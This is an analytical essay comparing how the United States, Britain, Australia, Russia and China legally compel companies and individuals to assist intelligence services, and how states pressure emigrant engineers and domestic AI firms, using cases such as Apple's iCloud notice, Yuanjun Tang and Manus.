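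Senator Ron Wyden thought this could turn ordinary workers into spies. His example was a night cleaner or guard whom the government forces to plug a USB drive into a server (Wyden, 2024, *Wyden Urges Colleagues to Reject Expanding Warrantless FISA 702 Surveillance*). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the definition covers almost any American business, since nearly all have phones, computers or wifi routers. Many of these businesses could not pick out one target's messages and might have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) direct access to their equipment.

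A Brennan Center analysis extends the list to plumbers and house cleaners, but acknowledges that the administration denied intending to use the definition so widely. *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified*, from the privacy campaign group Restore the Fourth, reports that the scope was later narrowed, though the details are secret. There is no public case of a cleaner receiving a directive.

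If Wyden's reading is right, this is the closest American surveillance law comes to ordering someone to take from a third party, because the cleaner would be taking a client's data. Even then, the directive could be used only to collect communications under court-approved procedures. It could not require an American engineer to copy a Chinese company's chip designs. The cleaner could challenge the directive before the FISC, although Wyden doubts that anyone without expensive, security-cleared lawyers would manage to.

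Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), but existing directives remain in force until their own expiry dates. Providers also keep their protection from lawsuits and their right to challenge a directive, and the court can still hold them in contempt. The current court orders end on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that date, unless Congress renews the law, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target.

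Companies that ignore a valid directive in the meantime face fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center. Yahoo resisted similar demands under an earlier law and lost in 2008. The case was fought in secret, and the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013.

National security letters are a narrower tool. A senior FBI official can sign one without asking a judge, but it can only make a company hand over records it holds, such as a subscriber's name and billing history, and not the content of messages. The letter usually bans the recipient from disclosing it. The recipient can challenge both the letter and the ban in federal court, and if it objects to the ban, the government has to go to court to defend the ban.

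### United Kingdom

The main British statute is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It lets a minister give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which obliges the operator to maintain the ability to help with investigations. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the notice. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to access anyone's data.

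As passed, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (GUARDINT, 2016) let the recipient of a notice refer it back to the minister and ignore the disputed part until the minister had reviewed it. Parliament weakened this protection in 2024 by barring operators from making changes during the review that would reduce the access they already provide.

Apple has publicly tested the power in a dispute with the British government over Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple cannot read most of what they store. In February 2025, after reports that the government had demanded access, Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain. It also took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance and the intelligence services.

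The British government would not admit that a notice existed. It asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep even the basic facts of Apple's claim private, but the judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). American officials also objected to the demand, and Britain reportedly withdrew it and issued a new one. *Computer Weekly*'s "Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor" records the end of Apple's first claim. "Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order" (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Apple was back before the tribunal to fight a version limited to British users.

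On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice exists, after ruling that the government had not shown that doing so would damage national security. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the authorities (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The notice's contents remain secret. Apple argues that the Act may not allow ministers to regulate the security a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires. The tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful.

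New users in Britain could not turn on the feature as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), and existing users will eventually have to turn it off. Martin concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it, while Apple maintains that it has never built a backdoor. Both claims can be true, because without the feature Apple holds the keys and can answer a warrant in the ordinary way.

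*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act contains a less familiar and much more broadly worded power. A minister can give a British operator a national security notice requiring "any conduct" that would facilitate an intelligence service's work under other legislation. The government's *National security notices code of practice* confirms that the Act does not exhaustively list what this conduct might involve. Any conduct the notice requires is lawful for all purposes in Britain.

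Read literally, those words could cover helping a British service get into a foreign company's network. But only telecommunications operators can receive a notice, a Judicial Commissioner has to approve it, and ministers may not use it mainly to avoid needing a warrant. A notice also gives no protection from prosecution abroad. No public evidence shows that a minister has used the power to make an operator steal technology, but the wording leaves more room for that than anything in the American statute.

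### Australia

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 created three ways to obtain help from communications providers. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice requires a provider to give help it can already give, and a technical capability notice requires it to build a new ability. Neither notice needs a judge's approval. The head of the relevant agency can issue an assistance notice, but both the attorney-general and the communications minister must approve a capability notice.

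The Act forbids notices that would force a provider to build a systemic weakness into its products. A provider can request that a technical expert and a retired senior judge assess a proposed capability notice, and it can seek judicial review. Disclosing a notice without permission can bring up to five years in prison, although the provider may consult a lawyer. A provider that does not comply has a defence if complying would have meant breaking a foreign country's law in that country, a defence that China's National Intelligence Law does not contain.

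During the debate over the bill, Australian software companies worried that the government could order one of their developers to insert a backdoor without telling the employer. The Act's definition of a provider begins with "a person", which can mean an individual. The Department of Home Affairs rejected this reading and said that notices go to companies, not to people in their role as employees. In 2020, James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended that Parliament make this explicit and cover individuals only if they are sole traders.

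Under the same Act, when the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) has a warrant to enter a computer, the attorney-general can also order a person who knows the system to help. That person may work for the computer's owner, and refusing can lead to prison. If the owner is the target, an employee could therefore have to help ASIO break into her own employer's system, and no provision requires ASIO to tell the employer.

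This order comes closer to creating a coerced insider by law than anything in the notice system. But it depends on a warrant for a particular computer, and the employee's task is to help officers get into it. It does not give ASIO a general power to send her looking for secrets at a foreign company, which is what people fear about China.

### Russia

Russia's 1995 law on the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic security agency, obliges state bodies, enterprises and other organisations to assist it. Communications firms must also install equipment that lets the agency carry out surveillance. Officers need a court's authorisation to intercept communications, but they do not have to show it to the firm. The European Court of Human Rights criticised this arrangement in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), because a firm that never sees the authorisation cannot tell when officers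 lack one.

Under Russian law, the FSB may recruit individuals to help it, openly or confidentially, only with their consent. Recruits can sign a contract and be paid. Russia's 1996 law on foreign intelligence also requires consent for confidential cooperation. On paper, a Russian citizen has more protection from recruitment than a Chinese one, since China's Article 7 has no equivalent rule on consent.

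How much the difference matters depends on how officers obtain consent. A person who signs because an official has threatened his business has consented on paper but has acted under compulsion. Russian law does not order people to become secret helpers, but the statute alone is not evidence that those who agreed were free to refuse.

Companies can refuse in public if they can bear the consequences. In 2017 the FSB demanded that the messaging service Telegram provide the means to decrypt users' messages. Telegram refused, a court fined it 800,000 roubles, and the Russian Supreme Court rejected its challenge. The authorities began trying to block the service in April 2018, gave up two years later, and have since restricted it again. Telegram could hold out partly because its founder and servers were outside Russia.

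### The American rule on trade secrets

American officials have long said that they spy for national security and do not steal to benefit American companies. Barack Obama made this a formal rule in January 2014 with Presidential Policy Directive 28. It allowed the collection of foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies or industries a commercial advantage. Joe Biden restated the rule in Executive Order 14086 in October 2022.

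The rule concerns the purpose of collection, so it does not put foreign companies off limits. The NSA may enter a foreign AI company's network to learn whether its models help an army design weapons, but not to give the company's training methods to an American competitor. The 2014 directive also specified that some economic aims, such as detecting sanctions violations, did not count as seeking a competitive advantage.

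Critics doubt that the line between spying for security and spying for commercial gain is as clear as officials suggest. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, and had entered Huawei's internal network. According to press reports, it obtained source code for Huawei's products. Officials could justify this as a way to investigate Huawei's ties to the Chinese military and spy on foreign users of its equipment. Huawei still lost control of its secrets, although the reports did not show that the NSA gave the code to an American rival.

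Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, has pointed out that the official promise is narrow. For instance, it does not rule out taking a foreign company's secrets to help American trade negotiators. A country whose companies already lead an industry also gives up relatively little by promising not to steal for them. This helps explain why countries trying to catch up find the rule self-serving, although it is not meaningless.

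The orders have two further weaknesses. First, both deal with signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, so their text does not cover an officer who recruits an engineer. Second, the national-security exception is harder to limit when the technology is AI. If a president decides that leadership in AI is itself a matter of national security, helping an American laboratory stay ahead could be seen as protecting the country. The wording against competitive advantage would still be an obstacle, but it is a presidential instruction that a later president can change, and a foreign company would struggle to enforce it in court.

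### Whether all states do the same

China's defenders compare democracies to China, and so has Donald Trump, who called the British demand on Apple "something that you hear about with China". The comparison has some force for orders to hand over data or change a product. The British and Australian laws are more explicit than China's National Intelligence Law about what companies must do, and American law attaches clearer penalties to refusal. A foreign customer who worries that a government might read his conversations with a chatbot has reason to ask about all these countries.

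The claim is much weaker for technology theft. The countries differ more clearly in why they collect intelligence, who reviews their demands, and whether anyone can refuse in public than in what their statutes order people to do. Neither China's laws nor the others discussed here plainly order a private citizen to steal from a foreign company.

The United States is the exception in having a published rule against collecting trade secrets for its companies. British law lets the foreign intelligence services work in the interests of the country's economic well-being, and Australian law has similar language. Russia's foreign intelligence law goes further and lists support for economic development and scientific and technical progress among the aims of spying. All of these countries, and China, endorsed a 2015 G20 statement against stealing intellectual property through computer networks to give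 companies a competitive advantage. Their endorsement shows that they recognise a distinction between spying for commercial advantage and other spying, but not that they respect it in practice.

Democracies differ in how much independent review they require before issuing an order. A British notice needs a judge's approval in advance. An American court approves the Section 702 programme but not each directive, and no judge approves a national security letter or an Australian notice before the government issues it. In all three countries, a court can rule against the government afterwards. The company in the 2022 FISC case won, and so did Apple on the question of secrecy. Congress responded to the FISC ruling by changing the law, which limits the value of that victory, but the government did have to go back to the legislature.

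The ability to refuse publicly may be the most useful difference for a company under pressure. In 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, opposed the order in an open letter, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. But that order was public from the start. Yahoo could not refuse publicly in 2008, and Apple could not confirm that it had received the British notice, even while fighting it.

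All these systems therefore impose secrecy, but they differ in whether a company can eventually escape it. In Britain and the United States, judges have released rulings about secret demands over the government's objections or after a delay. A Chinese company that published an open letter about an intelligence agency's request would risk punishment, even if the request was unlawful.

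## How governments put pressure on individuals

A government that cannot arrest an engineer abroad needs leverage to force her to help. For a threat to work, she has to believe that officials could carry it out, that they would bother to, and that doing as they ask would prevent it. The last belief is often the weakest, because an official who has obtained one document has good reason to ask for another.

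Most of the public evidence on such pressure concerns China, and most of the people targeted are dissidents, members of ethnic minorities or fugitives. Their cases show what threats officials can and will make, but not how often officials use them to obtain technology. Millions of people abroad have family or property in China, and those ties alone are not evidence that anyone has approached them.

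### Relatives at home

Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Madrid, sorts the ways Chinese authorities punish people's relatives into six types: loss of freedom, loss of income, loss of education, loss of housing, exit bans and physical violence. Cowhig describes how pressure on dissidents in China usually builds up. Police start with a friendly talk at the station, followed by a sterner one. They then go to the employer, who may deny bonuses to the person's coworkers, and to relatives, whose jobs or schooling may suffer. Cowhig expects people who refuse to cooperate with an intelligence service to get the same treatment, which is plausible but inferred from how police handle dissent.

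The testimony closest to compelled spying comes from Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. For its 2020 report *Nowhere Feels Safe*, Amnesty International gathered accounts from about 400 Uyghurs and members of other minorities in 22 countries. Some said that Chinese police had reached them through family in Xinjiang, demanded information about other Uyghurs abroad, and made the family's safety depend on their cooperation. These accounts probably come mostly from people who refused or stopped, since someone still informing would be unlikely to tell a human rights group.

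In 2023, a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make Xu Jin, a former Chinese official living in New Jersey, go back to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father to the United States to warn him of what would happen to the family if he stayed. They wanted Xu to return rather than to give them information, but pressure through relatives could serve either purpose.

This leverage mostly disappears once the relatives a person cares about have emigrated, and it weakens when they are estranged or have died. It can also weaken once officials carry out the threat. California Insider's *They Felt Safe in America Until Beijing Went After Their Parents* describes Gao Pu, whose parents led a church in Xi'an before the authorities jailed them in May 2025. Gao has to choose between censoring himself and putting them at further risk, yet he appears in the article with his name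 and photograph. Someone whose parents are already in prison has less to protect by staying silent, although officials can still offer to release them early.

An officer also has to know whom to approach. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, examine documents from Jinan University in Guangzhou, which runs a big data centre for overseas Chinese affairs. The university belongs to the United Front, the Communist Party's system for winning influence outside its own ranks. Feng and Tatlow link this system to a worldwide search for ethnic Chinese talent in the semiconductor industry. The centre's data could help an officer find engineers with family in China, but finding and courting talented people is different from threatening them.

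### Exit bans and withheld passports

An exit ban is a government order that stops a person from leaving the country. Chinese law allows exit bans on several grounds, including a risk to national security and an unresolved civil case. The threat of a ban is credible because officials can enforce it with very little effort, by having border officers turn the traveller back at the airport.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many exit bans are in force. Safeguard Defenders estimated in its 2023 report *Trapped* that they affect at least tens of thousands of people. The same year, Reuters found that cases mentioning exit bans in a database of Chinese court records had risen eightfold between 2016 and 2022. Most of these were civil cases, so the rise is weak evidence of political pressure. The American scholars Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen counted 128 exit-ban cases involving foreigners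 between 1995 and 2019.

Officials can pressure someone who stays abroad by stopping a visiting relative from leaving. Victor and Cynthia Liu, American siblings, travelled to China in June 2018 and could not leave until September 2021. They said officials were holding them to lure back their father, Liu Changming, a former bank executive whom China wanted for fraud. He had still not returned when the authorities let them go, so this kind of pressure may fail even after three years.

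A family visit can also put the insider within the government's reach. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that China had prevented an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving the country after he visited family there, reportedly because he had not declared his government job when he applied for a visa.

Chinese AI staff faced travel limits in the same year, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding passports. Neither outlet described an attempt to make anyone spy. The aim was apparently to keep knowledge in China, but an official who controls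 a researcher's travel could demand something in return for permission. Officials have also imposed exit bans on company founders, which gives them leverage over the companies.

An exit ban does not affect an engineer who stays out of the country and whose family can visit her elsewhere, but consulates still have some power over her because they can refuse to renew her passport. In 2015 a United Nations commission of inquiry reported that Eritrean consulates provided services only to citizens who paid a 2% income tax and, if they had fled the country, signed an admission of wrongdoing. An engineer on a temporary visa may badly need a valid passport, but she needs it much less once she has another citizenship.

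### The wish to go back

Emigrants may want to go home for a funeral, an ill parent or a holiday, and a state can refuse to let them in or make them afraid to come. Li Yanhe, editor-in-chief of the Taiwanese publisher Gusa Press, returned to Shanghai in March 2023 to cancel his household registration, the official record of where a Chinese citizen lives. Police arrested him, and a court convicted him of inciting secession in February 2025. A source told the Taipei Times (2025) that the Communist Party had threatened a heavier sentence if his family revealed how long his sentence was. The Taipei Times (2026) later reported that it was three years.

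A foreign passport does not necessarily protect someone from this pressure. In *Written Testimony of Peter Humphrey* (2024), Humphrey, a British corporate investigator, recalls how police in China detained him and his wife. Police interrogated them daily. At first, officers from the Ministry of State Security (MSS) also questioned them and tried to pin an espionage charge on them. The detention centre withheld treatment for his prostate cancer.

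There is no sign that anyone asked Li or Humphrey to spy, but cases like theirs make an implied threat more credible. An officer who asks a visiting engineer for a favour doesn't need to mention detention for her to think of it. The risk matters less to someone who can meet her family in a third country, and she may no longer want to go back after her parents die.

### Property and pensions

Officials and courts can often seize a flat that an emigrant still owns, or stop the pension her parents live on. Hong Kong has used this power against whole groups as well as individuals. Since 2021 its pension funds have refused early payouts to many people who moved to Britain using British National (Overseas) passports, because the government no longer recognises those passports. In 2025 its police charged the father of Anna Kwok, a wanted activist living in the United States, over an attempt to withdraw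 money from her insurance policy.

A financial claim can also follow someone abroad. *He escaped China. Harassment followed him to a New York courtroom* (Tsai, 2025) describes the case of Ma Ju, a Hui Muslim who once ran a mining investment business in Gansu. In sworn statements, Ma said that party officials had repeatedly urged him to join a political advisory body. He moved to the United States and became a prominent critic of the Chinese government. A Chinese state-owned enterprise then asked a court on Long Island to enforce a 2017 Gansu judgment against him, which he considers corrupt. The court ordered him to pay $12.5 million, and he was appealing in March 2025. The court did not find that the claim was retaliation, and a state-owned creditor might pursue a genuine debt in the same way.

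Threats to property put little pressure on people who have sold what they owned or who earn far more abroad than their remaining property is worth. Many AI researchers are probably in this position, but their parents may still depend on a home and a pension in China.

### Scholarships and employers

Some students take on obligations to the state before they leave to study abroad. In 2023 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the newsroom CORRECTIV reported on contracts from the China Scholarship Council, which funds Chinese doctoral students abroad. The contracts required students to report regularly to Chinese diplomats and to return to China for two years after their studies. Guarantors in China were liable if a student broke the terms.

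The threat is credible because the penalty is in a signed contract and the guarantor lives in the home country. But the debt is limited, and a graduate with a job at an AI company could often repay it. An employer that has sent a researcher abroad, or is keeping a post open for her, can put similar pressure on her until she finds another job.

Students who help an intelligence service are not necessarily acting under pressure. An analyst quoted in the Miami Herald said that Chinese agencies frequently give tasks to students, many of whom may be keen to help because they think it will benefit their careers.

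### Earlier favours that have become incriminating

Sometimes a recruiter gains leverage from what the person has already done. The recruiter pays for a harmless report, then asks for something more sensitive. By the time the person understands who the client is, the recruiter has a record of payments and messages that could end her career. ICIJ's *Transnational repression* describes a 2026 warning from intelligence agencies about online approaches of this kind, some involving payments of hundreds or thousands of dollars. The agencies said that recruiters may coax people into revealing compromising personal information.

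The threat to expose an asset is weaker than it looks, because a service that carries it out loses a source and reveals its methods, which gives it good reason not to follow through. The asset can also remove much of the danger by confessing first, if she can expect leniency.

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) encourages citizens to report approaches by foreign intelligence services. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026), a Chinese state media report, relays the ministry's account of a researcher surnamed Zhang, who had worked on a classified project before going abroad. A man who claimed to work for an investment consulting firm gave him dinners, gifts and trips, then a well-paid contract to consult on academic subjects. Zhang later realised that he had disclosed details of Chinese research projects. He refused to be recruited and reported the attempt,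 and the authorities did not hold him liable. The ministry publishes such stories to persuade other people to come forward, so they are poor evidence of how it usually treats those who do.

### How a person might weigh the choice

Someone facing a threat has to compare two risks. In a simple model, she complies when:

chance of punishment for refusing × cost of that punishment > chance of being caught × cost of being caught + moral cost of helping

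The moral cost is how bad she would feel about betraying her employer or country, even if nobody ever found out.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an official asks an engineer at an American AI company to copy some files, and hints that her father might otherwise lose his pension and his freedom to travel. She rates how bad each outcome would be on a scale where going to prison herself is 100. She rates her father's punishment at 60 and thinks there is a 30% chance of it if she refuses, so the expected harm of refusing is 18. If she copies the files, she sees a 10% chance of being caught and imprisoned, which gives 10, and she adds 5 because she thinks copying them is wrong. The total for copying is 15, which is less than 18, so she complies.

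Now suppose that her company has a safe way to report the approach. It moves her to another project, so that she can truthfully tell the official that she no longer has access, and it pays for a lawyer to help her father. She now puts the chance of punishment at 15% and its cost at 40. She still sees a 10% chance that reporting will damage her career, which she rates at 50. Reporting has become her best option, unless the company has a habit of treating people who report as suspects:

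| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and tell nobody | 30% × 60 | 18 |
| Copy the files | 10% × 100 + 5 | 15 |
| Report through a safe channel | 15% × 40 + 10% × 50 | 11 |
| Report to a company that distrusts people who report | 15% × 40 + 40% × 50 | 26 |

The result depends heavily on how likely she thinks punishment is. If she put the chance below 25%, she would expect refusing to harm her less than copying the files. Hardly anyone knows the real chance, so an officer can succeed by exaggerating it. If her father had already emigrated, the harm from punishment might be only 10, which would reduce the expected harm of refusing to 3.

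She may also be wrong to assume that the official will ask only once. If she ended up making five deliveries, each with a separate 10% chance of detection, her overall chance of getting caught would be about 41%. Complying would then be far worse for her than refusing. This is one reason for a recruiter to start with a small request and avoid mentioning the next.

Real people do not calculate this neatly, and a frightened person may fix on the worst outcome however unlikely it is. The model is still useful because it separates the factors an employer or government could change. Harsher penalties for spies worsen the consequences of complying but do nothing to protect the father. They may also make someone who has already helped once afraid to report it.

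### Liren Lai and Yuance Chen

On 30 October 2026, a US court sentenced two Chinese nationals, Liren "Ryan" Lai and Yuance Chen, to 30 months in prison each, followed by three years of supervised release. Both had pleaded guilty, Lai in December 2025 and Chen in February 2026, to acting and conspiring to act as agents of China without notifying the US attorney general, according to IANS's *Two Chinese agents jailed in US military case* (2026).

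According to the prosecutors' account in the Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026), Lai and Chen began working for the MSS no later than May 2021. Lai recruited Chen and at first was the link between him and MSS officers, who later gave Chen assignments directly. Prosecutors say that in January 2022, while both were in China, the two men arranged for people in the United States to leave a backpack containing about $10,000 in a locker in Livermore, California. *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals*, the department's announcement of the original charges, described the cash as payment for national security information that the MSS had already received.

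Chen then gathered information about the US Navy. In spring 2022 he travelled to Washington state and obtained photographs of Naval Base Kitsap, according to KIRO 7's *Chinese nationals sentenced for intelligence operations involving Naval Base Kitsap* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *FBI Arrests Two Chinese Nationals for Spying on the U.S. Navy* cites an allegation that he was also assigned to visit a recruitment centre in California to identify new recruits. In May 2025 Lai was told to arrange a second payment, of about $20,000, according to EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026). The FBI arrested both men that June. The case did not concern AI.

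The claim of coercion comes from The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), which reports that both men said after their arrest that they were not free to refuse the MSS. The article cites no court filing, interview or witness for this. It also garbles Chen's name and wrongly calls Jensen Huang Nvidia's former chief executive. It reports that Chen secured a Navy employee as a source, but the Justice Department, as quoted in Semblen's *A second read* (2026), said that he collected identifying information about one. The article is therefore too weak a source to establish what the two men claimed, let alone whether it was true.

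According to the Justice Department's announcement, the men "agreed" to work under the ministry's direction. Their circumstances mean they could still have been pressured, more so for Lai, who had travelled from China on a tourist visa shortly before his arrest. Chen had more protection as a permanent resident of the United States with an American wife, but he was in Guangzhou in 2022, where the ministry could reach him.

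Money might explain Chen's conduct instead. ClearanceJobs' *DOJ Charges Two in Chinese Espionage Plot Targeting U.S. Navy Personnel* (2025) interprets the criminal complaint as showing that he was paid, although the article wrongly calls him a naturalised American citizen. The $10,000 in the locker was for somebody else, so it is not evidence either way.

### Yuanjun Tang

The pressure is easier to trace in the case of Yuanjun Tang, a 69-year-old Chinese dissident in New York. Neumeister reported Tang's sentencing on 12 November 2026 for the Associated Press in *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US*. Tang had taken part in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and spent 12 years in a Chinese prison. He defected to Taiwan in 2002, received asylum in the United States and became an American citizen in July 2018.

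By then, according to prosecutors, he was already passing information to the MSS. He reported on dozens of people from at least 2018 to 2023, and helped a Chinese handler join an online group chat he had started with 140 Chinese Americans. He also agreed to photograph and record protests, including a 2023 event commemorating the victims of Tiananmen. He pleaded guilty in September 2025 to failing to register as a Chinese agent. Like the case of Lai and Chen, his case did not involve AI.

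Tang's lawyer, Michael Bradley, said Tang had desperately wanted to see his ailing parents and brother in China, and had met a man who thought he could arrange a visit. Tang did not know the man was a spy until he reached China, where he learned that his mother and brother had already died. Tang told the judge he had betrayed his ideology to see his parents again.

Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison. Four people who believe Tang's spying harmed them spoke in court. Several said they found the deaths of relatives in China suspicious, and one man believed that a knife attack on him had not been random. Judge John Koeltl said such claims could not be proven and gave Tang three years' probation.

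If the lawyer's account is right, the MSS used Tang's wish to go home as leverage, but it is less clear that the MSS compelled him. If China would otherwise have kept him out, a visit in return for information left him better off than before anyone approached him, which makes the arrangement look like an offer. But the state would have been demanding information in return for something that governments normally owe their citizens. The pressure may also have grown once he was in China, where an officer could have had him arrested, though the reported account includes no explicit threat.

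Tang's wish to see his family better explains how his contact with the MSS began than why he informed for about five years. He may have hoped for further visits or feared exposure, and he also received about $4,200 a year.

### How far to believe a claim of coercion

Defendants have a motive to claim they were pressured, even if the pressure falls short of a legal defence of duress, but someone who really was pressured would say the same thing. A light sentence doesn't show whether the claim is true either. Tang received probation, but the judge's reported remarks were about whether the harm to other people could be proven. A court convicted Shujun Wang of conspiring to act as an illegal agent after he sent information on activists to the Chinese government. HRIC, a human rights group, reports that he was sentenced to time served and supervised release.

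Someone who was paid may still have been coerced. In the illustrative example, the engineer's reluctance to copy the files is set at 15. A payment that she values at 4 lowers this to 11, so she still wouldn't help for money alone, and the threat remains decisive. If she valued the payment at 20, she would help even without the threat. Investigators therefore need to ask whether the money was enough to explain what someone did. Tang received roughly $350 a month, which seems little for betraying his friends, but some people do spy for small sums.

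Court records also omit many of the people whom governments have approached. Someone who refuses and suffers no consequences has little reason to talk about it, and someone whose refusal costs a relative their job may keep quiet to protect the rest of the family. People who comply without getting caught are missing too. The known cases therefore cannot show what share of approaches involve threats, or how often refusal leads to punishment.

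A claim of coercion is more convincing if the defendant made it before being arrested, or if evidence outside the defendant's control supports it, such as a threatening message or an exit ban on a relative soon after a refusal. Tang spoke to the FBI in June 2023, more than two years before he pleaded guilty. Agents warned him that his phone probably contained Chinese malware, and according to prosecutors, he confessed to doing tasks for the MSS in return for the annual payments. If he also mentioned pressure or his parents at that meeting, a full record of it would be better evidence of his motives than anything his lawyer said at sentencing.

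## How governments use domestic companies

A company that depends on its home market cannot escape its government's reach as easily as an engineer who emigrates. The state licenses it, often buys from it, and can investigate it at any time. Officials can therefore enlist the company without issuing an order under an intelligence law, and often without threatening it.

### What gives officials leverage over a firm

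The Chinese state sometimes buys a very small company stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the group behind TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That director can see board papers and vote, which matters much more than the 1% stake. The American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but without a board seat.

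The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. China's Company Law requires firms to provide the "necessary conditions" for Party activities, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. By the Party's count, about 73% of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. A branch gives officials a way to reach staff without going through management, though it may do little more than hold study sessions. Since most firms have a branch, having one is poor evidence that a particular firm helps the intelligence services.

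Licences give officials more direct leverage over companies. A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York. Within days the regulator had opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the New York exchange, and in July 2022 the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). The dispute was about data and foreign listings, not spying, but other executives will have seen how severely the regulator can punish a company.

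When a government makes a contract or subsidy depend on a firm's cooperation, it is making a threat if the firm would have received it anyway, and an offer if not. Such pressure is hard to prove in any country. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the American telephone company Qwest, claimed in court papers that the NSA had denied Qwest a contract because he refused in 2001 to join a programme he thought illegal. He made this unproven claim while defending himself against charges of insider trading, of which a jury convicted him in 2007.

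### The founders of Manus

Officials can also restrict the people who run a company. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It started in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In December Meta announced it was buying Manus, which would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities opened a review and noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

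In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The two men could still travel within China, and Manus was looking for legal help, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

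Meta maintained that the $2 billion deal "complied fully with applicable law". eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* reports that one of the Financial Times's sources called unwinding it an "extreme outcome" that would be messy, because Meta had already begun to absorb Manus's 100 employees and its software. A month later, on 27 April, the commission prohibited the acquisition and required everyone involved to withdraw, in a one-line statement that gave no reasons (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

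None of these reports alleges espionage. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving when they may face an investigation, and the authorities apparently wanted to keep a Chinese-built company out of American hands. The case is still useful evidence about leverage, because the founders had moved themselves and their headquarters to another country, yet an agency could restrict them once they answered its summons. Officials who can restrict the head of an AI company in this way could ask for something else in return for lifting the restriction, such as technical information about a foreign partner, though there is no sign that they did so here.

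### A duty to report software flaws

Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required makers of software and networked equipment to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. This gives the state valuable technical information without officials having to approach each company. The rule also restricts publication of flaws before a fix is ready, and forbids anyone to pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

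A product's maker needs the details of a flaw to write a fix, but an intruder can use the same details to break in until customers have installed it. It therefore matters a great deal who besides the maker receives reports of flaws.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the route of these reports in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The ministry shares what it collects with China's national computer emergency centre, which gives its technology partners access to reports. Those partners include the Beijing bureau of the MSS and Beijing Topsec, a security company with past links to military hacking.

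Cary and Del Rosso showed that the MSS could obtain the reports, but not that it used a particular one in an attack. Microsoft offered slightly more evidence of such use in 2022, when it suggested that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from timing, and the hackers might have found the flaws themselves.

The ministry expects companies to report software flaws to it early, and it punished Alibaba's cloud business for not doing so. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of websites and services use to record their activity. He told the volunteers who maintain it, as security researchers normally do, and this protected computer users everywhere, including in China. The ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later from someone else.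 It imposed a mild penalty, suspending Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months.

The reporting rule compels companies by formal order. It is much more precise than the National Intelligence Law because it specifies the information, the recipient and the deadline. It resembles Western orders that make companies hand over data they already hold, except that it applies automatically and covers flaws that haven't been fixed yet. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

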